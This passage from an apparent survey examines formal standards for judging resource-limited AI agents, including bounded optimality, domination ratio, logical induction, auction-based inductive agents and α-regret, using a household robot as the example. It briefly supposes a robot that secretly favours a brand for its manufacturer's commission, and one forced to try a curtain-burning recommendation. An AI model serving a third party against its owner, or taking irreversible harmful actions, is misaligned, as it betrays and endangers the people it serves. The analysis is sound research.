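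Rich and colleagues argue that this answer only moves the difficulty from the mind to evolution, which would have to solve an NP-hard problem. Lieder and Griffiths can reply that they expect only an approximate solution, but they would then need to show why a good approximation is easy to find. Lieder and Griffiths also present resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, not a new standard for judging people. Anyone who turns it into a standard for AI agents needs a separate argument for doing so.

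Another answer is to do the calculation in advance. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* treats thinking as a sequential decision problem, in which the states are a person's possible beliefs and the actions are computations. Each computation carries a penalty, and the final reward is the expected utility of the decision. A computer solves this problem to find a good heuristic, which people can then learn. But according to *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, finding the best strategies for thinking takes so much computation that one of the founders of this approach eventually abandoned it.

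### Other standards for agents with limits

Bounded optimality changes what an agent has to do, but it still measures success by expected utility. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption that rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility and that designers should build AI systems accordingly. One alternative they suggest is a tool-like system whose preferences are only locally coherent, so that no single utility function represents them. For example, a robot might consistently rank routes to the shop by time and recipes by taste, but have no ranking that compares a faster route with a tastier recipe.

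They also argue that preferences change with time and context, and so cannot be the target of alignment for a system with a broad range of tasks. If they are right, even the best program the robot's machine can run could be maximizing the wrong thing. But without a single utility function, the principal can't use OPT − V to measure how far the robot falls short, and she needs another way to tell a good robot from a poor one.

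Zhi-Xuan and Franklin, who both worked on that paper, also contributed to *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which limits the effort an AI system puts into thinking. The paper starts from the idea that the system should act on agreements that the people it affects would endorse under the right conditions. Working out such agreements takes a lot of time and effort, so the paper proposes that the system approximate them with heuristics that trade off accuracy against effort. For instance, if two people share a house and disagree about the heating, a robot might split the difference on an ordinary evening but consult them both before replacing the boiler.

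Some proposals in AI safety use resource rationality to describe the human instead. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that researchers use it because AI systems must serve people with limited cognitive abilities, who may not have fully rational preferences. For example, a robot that knows its owner is often distracted shouldn't conclude from one wrong answer that she dislikes apples.

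*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes bounded rationality as a way to think about whether an AI agent works correctly. Part of such an agent's job is to manage its own limits by deciding how much computation, money and human attention to use for each decision, and how much risk to take.

| Standard | Requirement for the agent | Requirement for the designer |
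|---|---|---|
| Exact maximization | Follow an optimal policy | Write a program that finds one in time |
| Bounded optimality | Match the best program on its machine | Specify the expected problems and find that program |
| Asymptotic bounded optimality | Match every rival if its own machine is k times faster | Find such a program with a small k |
| Resource rationality | Use heuristics with the best balance of value and cost | Set the cost of thinking and find the heuristics |
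| Local coherence (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Choose consistently within a limited context | Decide where consistency matters |
| Resource-rational contractualism (Levine and colleagues) | Approximate what the affected people would agree to | Provide heuristics with a moral justification |
| Bounded rationality (*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*) | Pursue goals within its limits, including limits on deliberation | Set those limits |

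### Who is to blame for a shortfall?

Suppose the shopping robot runs full search when c is 0.02. The best basket is worth 10, but the robot earns 7.9 after the owner's wait. Suppose also that some program nobody has discovered would earn 9.6 on the same machine, and that the greedy program, at 9.0, is the best that the designer could have found. The shortfall of 2.1 then has three parts:

- 0.4 is due to the machine, because no program on it can earn more than 9.6.
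- 0.6 is due to the difficulty of finding the best program.
- 1.1 is due to the designer, who could have used the greedy program.

Bounded optimality excuses only the first part, so it counts the second part against the robot even if no designer could have avoided it. Excusing the second part as well requires an account of which programs a designer could have found, and a designer who works for longer will find more of them. Criteria based on findable improvements are attempts to give such an account.

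Someone also chose the hardware. If a faster machine would raise the robot's earnings by 0.8 a trip and cost the owner less than that, whoever chose the slower machine is partly responsible for the loss.

This accounting assigns no fault to the robot itself, because its program determines how long it thinks and what it buys. Saying that the robot was at fault can still be useful if it tells us what to repair. A robot that stopped thinking after a fraction of a second when it had two free minutes needs a different stopping rule, while one that had no time left needs a faster method or a faster machine.

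A robot that favours brand A to earn a commission for its manufacturer would fail the standard of exact bounded optimality if another program that could run on its hardware would serve the owner even slightly better. But to show this, the owner would have to produce a better program. Without one, she can't rule out the manufacturer's claim that the robot is doing the best its hardware allows.

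## Can the standard be stated by rank or by the absence of a findable improvement?

An owner who can't compute OPT could set a standard that doesn't refer to it. She could require the robot's policy to be better than most others, or require that nobody can find a better one in a reasonable time.

### Counting the policies that do no better

In combinatorial optimization, the usual measure of rank is the domination ratio. Gutin and Yeo credit it to Glover and Punnen (1997) in *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms and Problems*. A solution's domination ratio is the share of all solutions, including itself, that are not better than it. An algorithm's domination ratio is the lowest ratio of any solution it returns for problems of a given size. For example, five towns allow 12 round trips. If the trips' lengths are 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 9, 9, 11, 11, 12, 14 and 15, a trip of length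 6 has a domination ratio of 9/12, because only three trips are shorter.

For an agent, we compute the domination ratio by counting policies. If the robot in the fruit problem can ask at most one question, it has six deterministic policies, worth 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 0. Buying apples without asking is worth 6, so its domination ratio is 5/6. This ratio stays the same if we replace every expected value V with any increasing function of V, such as V³, whereas the range-normalized shortfall stays the same only under changes of zero point and unit. The function has to apply to expected values, because taking the logarithm of each outcome's utility can change which policy is best.

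Rank also depends on which policies we count. Suppose the robot can't ask, so buying oranges is the worse of two policies. If the shop also stocked 98 fruits the owner has no use for, buying oranges would still be worth 4, but it would be the second best of 100 policies.

A policy of fairly high value can have the lowest possible rank. Suppose three robots must do three chores, one each, and the table shows how many minutes each robot needs for each chore.

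| | Dishes | Laundry | Floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Robot 2 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Robot 3 | 11 | 21 | 30 |

A greedy planner picks the quickest pairing, then the quickest of those left, and so on. Its assignment takes 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 minutes, while the other five take between 42 and 52. Gutin and Yeo prove that, for any number of robots, the greedy planner can produce the worst possible assignment. They also describe a method for planning round trips on maps where a detour is never shorter than the direct road. Its trip is never more than twice as long as the shortest, but on some of these maps it is the longest possible.

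Conversely, an efficient algorithm can guarantee a good rank in some problems where it can't guarantee a good ratio. If the distances between towns can be any numbers, finding a round trip within a constant factor of the shortest is NP-hard. *A domination algorithm for {0,1}-instances of the travelling salesman problem* (Kühn, Osthus and Patel, 2014) reports an efficient algorithm that still finds a trip at least as good as about half of all trips. Gutin and colleagues call a problem DOM-easy if an efficient algorithm guarantees a domination ratio of at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p, and DOM-hard otherwise. The table lists results from Gutin and Yeo and from Kühn and colleagues.

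| Problem | Domination ratio that an efficient algorithm guarantees |
|---|---|
| Shortest round trip, any distances | About 1/2 on large maps |
| Separating quarrelling pairs with two rooms | More than 0.025 |
| Satisfying as many 3SAT clauses as possible | A fixed share above 0 |
| Dividing numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums | Approaches 1 as the list grows |
| Inviting the most guests without a quarrel | Not even 1/p(n), unless P = NP |

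The last problem is DOM-hard because large parties contain so many smaller ones. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people could come without a quarrel. Any selection from those 500 is also free of quarrels, so there are at least 2⁵⁰⁰ valid guest lists. At most about one valid list in 10¹⁰³ has 20 or fewer guests, so an algorithm that finds a party of only 20 ranks near the bottom. An algorithm with a decent rank would therefore have to find a large party, which is NP-hard.

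### The best of 459 draws

If a robot can draw policies at random and compare them, it can reach a high rank without understanding the problem. Each draw has at least a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, so the chance that N draws all miss is at most 0.99^N. This is below 1% once

N ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2.

So 459 draws are enough to meet the criterion with at most a 1% chance of failure, whether there are a thousand policies or 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The criterion is nontrivial because a single random policy misses the top 1% about 99 times in 100.

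Proving such a rank without random draws is much harder. For maps on which every distance is 0 or 1, Kühn and colleagues give a deterministic algorithm with a domination ratio of at least 1 − 6n^(−1/28), where n is the number of towns. This bound is above 0 only when n is more than about 6 × 10²¹.

Random drawing can reach the top millionth with about 4.6 million draws, but it becomes impractical if the required share shrinks exponentially. Kühn and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a place in the top e^(−n^ε) for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2.

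Useful policies can be rarer still. In the row of rooms with coloured levers, suppose there are 50 colours and only one way of assigning up or down to them gets the robot through. The chance that 459 random policies include that assignment is about one in 2.5 trillion, so the best of them almost certainly fails. But all the failing policies are worth the same, so each has a domination ratio of 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, which ranks it in the top 1% even though it leaves the robot stuck in a room.

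Counting only strictly worse policies would give the stuck robot a score of 0, but it would also give 0 to an optimal policy in a problem where all policies are equally good. Breaking the ties doesn't help much either. If the owner pays a cent for each door and a thousand dollars for getting through, the best of 459 draws might earn about 50 cents.

The robot must also find out which of its 459 policies is best. If utility runs from 0 to 1, about 57,000 simulated runs of each policy, or 26 million in all, are enough to estimate every policy's value to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. The policy with the highest estimate is then within 0.02 of the best one drawn. Its rank may still be poor, because most policies may lie within 0.02 of one another. In the empty house with 10,000 guests, a random policy almost never succeeds, so every simulation ends in failure and all 459 policies get the same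 estimate. Exact evaluation would distinguish them, but it is PP-complete for policies written as short programs.

### How rarely a random program does as well

Instead of counting every policy equally, we could give some more weight than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in *Measuring Optimization Power* that we judge a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is, relative to a probability measure over all possible plans. Vanessa Kosoy develops a measure of this kind in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (2023). One version scores a policy π by the highest value, over all utility functions U and prior beliefs M, of

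log₂(1/p) − K(U, M).

Here p is the probability that a random program achieves at least as much expected utility as π under U and M. Each extra bit of length roughly halves a program's chance of being drawn. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that specifies U and M.

Kosoy wants to measure to what extent a system is an agent and what goal it pursues. Without K, every policy would look like a perfect agent, because every policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards only that policy. Specifying such a function takes about as many bits as specifying the policy, so subtracting K cancels the advantage of choosing one. A principal who has already stated her utility function and knows the agent's beliefs needs only the first part, log₂(1/p). If one random program in a million does as well as the robot's, the robot scores about 20 bits.

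Regular behaviour is less rare when we sample programs at random instead of policies. In the empty house, a robot may need to repeat the same 30 switch settings for each of 10,000 guests. A random list of 300,000 settings has a negligible chance of doing this. A program needs only the 30 settings and a short loop, so a random program does it with probability perhaps 2⁻¹³⁰.

A policy therefore can't score much more than the length of its own shortest program, since a random draw might produce that program. This means the score doesn't measure how close the robot is to OPT. The best policy in the fruit problem fits in a few lines, so it gets a low score even though it can't be improved. An owner who required a score of 50 bits in every problem would reject it.

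High scores are also hard to verify. An evaluator drawing programs would need about 10¹⁸ of them to confirm a score of 60 bits. *A universal score for optimizers*, which proposes a similar score, rules out this naive approach even for an agent that plays chess. Kosoy slightly prefers a different version, which replaces log₂(1/p) with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π. Whether the two versions always agree up to a constant is an open question. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general.

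### Improvements that a critic can find

Under the other approach, an agent meets the standard if no efficient critic can find a change that would serve the principal better. How demanding the standard is depends on which changes the critic considers.

Suppose a robot has to visit ten houses on each side of a river, and the only cost is a toll of 1 for each crossing. Its route alternates between the two sides and crosses 20 times, which is the worst possible. A critic may rearrange the houses on the north bank in any order, as long as the route still alternates. An efficient algorithm can find the best of the 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements, but they all cross 20 times, so the critic finds no improvement. The best route crosses only twice. A critic who may reverse a stretch of the route can save two crossings with a single reversal. Gutin and Yeo use this example to show that a larger set of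 alternatives doesn't always lead to a better solution.

We could instead allow any efficient program as a critic. For a single problem, though, some short program contains the best answer, so only an optimal agent would pass. The theories that follow avoid this because they cover an endless series of problems, and a critic's finite program can't store all the answers.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

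*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to beliefs about logic and mathematics. The agent's probabilities serve as prices. If the agent gives a claim a probability of 0.5, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents, and the share pays a dollar if the claim is true. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the agent must set prices before the proofs arrive. A trader is an efficient program that buys and sells every day. The agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

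Under the logical induction criterion, an error counts against the agent only if an efficient trader can exploit it. Suppose that each day the agent has to price a new share that pays $1 if a certain formula is satisfiable. About 30% of the formulas are satisfiable, in no pattern that an efficient program can detect. If the agent keeps the price at 50 cents, a trader who sells it one share a day earns 20 cents a day on average, and the total profit grows without limit. The price therefore has to approach 30 cents to meet the criterion. That is still far from the true value of each share, which is either $1 or nothing, but efficient agents can't avoid such errors in general, by Dagum and Luby's theorem.

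The usual justification for probability theory requires that nobody be able to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient program be able to construct one.

They also give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It merges the traders into one large firm and limits how much each can lose. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm's trades would gain almost nothing, however the claims turn out. Such prices exist because traders must respond gradually to small changes in price.

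The algorithm is computable but not efficient, so it doesn't show that an efficient agent can meet the criterion. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, calls it a partial solution. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm isn't designed to make decisions, and that its good properties hold only in the limit or after slow convergence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task.

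### Programs that keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward as a number from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The critics are programs, which they call hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions:

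- **No overestimation.** In the limit, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The sum of reward minus promise over these tests must fall towards minus infinity, as measured in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

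Suppose the robot can take a sure 0.6 every day or a reward equal to some remote binary digit of π, which nobody can predict. Choosing between them by coin toss earns 0.55 on average. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. The payment always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's sum stays at 0. Coverage therefore allows the robot to estimate less than 0.6 only finitely many times. Since the robot also may not overestimate, it must earn at least 0.6 on average in the limit, which a coin toss does not achieve. For a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.9, the sum falls by about 0.4 per test, so the robot may reject it.

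Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance each round. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it always gets another chance, but the total paid to all hypotheses, averaged over rounds, goes to zero.

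If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t) in round t, this agent needs only slightly more time. Time proportional to g(t) is not enough if the agent infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1. If it were, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis. The agent can therefore meet the criterion against hypotheses with slightly less computing power than its own.

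Two theorems give lower bounds on the average reward of an agent that meets the criterion. If an efficient program can always identify an option that yields at least some known reward, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of those guaranteed rewards. The same holds for an option whose rewards look random to an efficient observer, with their mean in place of the guaranteed reward. These bounds make the criterion nontrivial, but they give no guarantee relative to OPT when no hypothesis provides a way to get near it.

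Designers know how to build an auction agent, but not a bounded-optimal one. However, Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that an auction agent behaves reasonably only in the limit.

### Any finite run of mistakes

A household robot that makes a hundred decisions a day makes about 365,000 in ten years. It could make all of them badly, start the auction afterwards, and still satisfy both conditions, because the conditions concern only what happens in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for beliefs, that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days. So no finite record of the robot's behaviour can show that it violates such a criterion.

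Even an auction that starts on the first day can be extremely slow. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest an allowance of 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5, the tenth could earn 0.9, and the others are no use. The tenth hypothesis can win only when its balance exceeds 0.5, and until then its allowance is its only income. Reaching that balance takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds, or about ninety trillion years at one decision per second.

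With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), it would take only about 660 rounds. Both allowances meet the requirements of the proof, so a robot that learns in minutes and one that never learns in its owner's lifetime both satisfy the criterion. To distinguish between them, a principal has to specify how fast the robot must learn.

### Regret against a multiple of the optimum

For many problems, research on online learning does provide a rate at which an agent's regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Regret is the difference between the agent's average reward and the average reward of the best fixed decision, chosen with hindsight.

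But an efficient agent can't achieve this in every problem. Suppose the owner who has a long list of wishes about her lamps shows the robot one wish a day, drawn at random, after it has set the lamps. If the robot's regret became small, its settings would satisfy nearly as much of the whole list as the best setting does. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (2016) makes the general point that an efficient learner with vanishing regret yields an efficient method for coming within any additive error of the optimum. For the lamps, Håstad's theorem rules out such a method unless P equals NP.

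Sham Kakade, Adam Kalai and Katrina Ligett therefore compared the learner with a multiple of the optimum. For costs, the α-regret after T rounds is

(average cost of the agent's decisions) − α × (average cost of the best fixed decision).

The factor α comes from an approximation algorithm. In *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* (2018), the algorithm takes any list of non-negative costs and returns a decision whose cost is at most α times the minimum.

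For example, suppose the host of the dinner party gives one every week. Each time, he has to leave out at least one member of each quarrelling pair, and he learns only afterwards how much each absent person minded. If he knew in advance how much each person would mind, an efficient approximation algorithm would find a valid list of people to leave out whose total displeasure is at most twice the minimum, so α is 2. In outline, a learner keeps a target for how often to leave out each person, and lowers it for people who minded a lot. It then uses the approximation algorithm to look for a lottery over valid lists that leaves nobody out more often than their target. If there is none, the learner uses the algorithm's results to decide which targets to raise.

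Garber (2017), in *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms*, reduces the α-regret at a rate of T^(−1/3) with an average of about log T calls to the approximation algorithm per round. If the α-regret were exactly 10 × T^(−1/3), it would be 1 after 1,000 parties and 0.5 after 8,000. The total excess could still grow to 1,000 over the first 1,000 parties, but the host would have a limit on his losses after any number of parties.

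The efficient algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues for repeated assistance games have a guarantee of this type, with a multiple of 1 − 1/e.

Whether the criterion is nontrivial depends on the multiple that efficient algorithms can reach. It is nontrivial for the party with two rooms if the best arrangement separates nearly all the quarrelling pairs. It is trivial for the lamps, because a coin toss achieves every multiple that efficient algorithms can guarantee. Unlike rank, a multiple also depends on where the zero of utility is set.

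Comparing the robot with the best fixed decision can make the standard too lenient. If the owner wants apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends, a robot that always buys apples does as well as the best fixed choice of fruit, so it has no regret. To require more, she has to count whole policies, such as a rule that takes the day into account, as decisions, but near-optimal policies may again be hard to find.

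### Mistakes that allow no second try

Learning from a mistake helps an agent only if it can still recover. In Kosoy's example, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of −1 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, no way of choosing guarantees that its regret will vanish. A robot faces the same problem if it must open one of two unmarked valves and the wrong one would ruin the house.

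The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues aims only at the reward for the current decision and ignores later consequences. Coverage also requires it to test every hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. If the list includes a program that recommends setting fire to the curtains and always promises a reward of 1, the robot can't keep rejecting that program without ever trying it. The owner can take such programs off the list, but she has to recognize them before the robot tries them.
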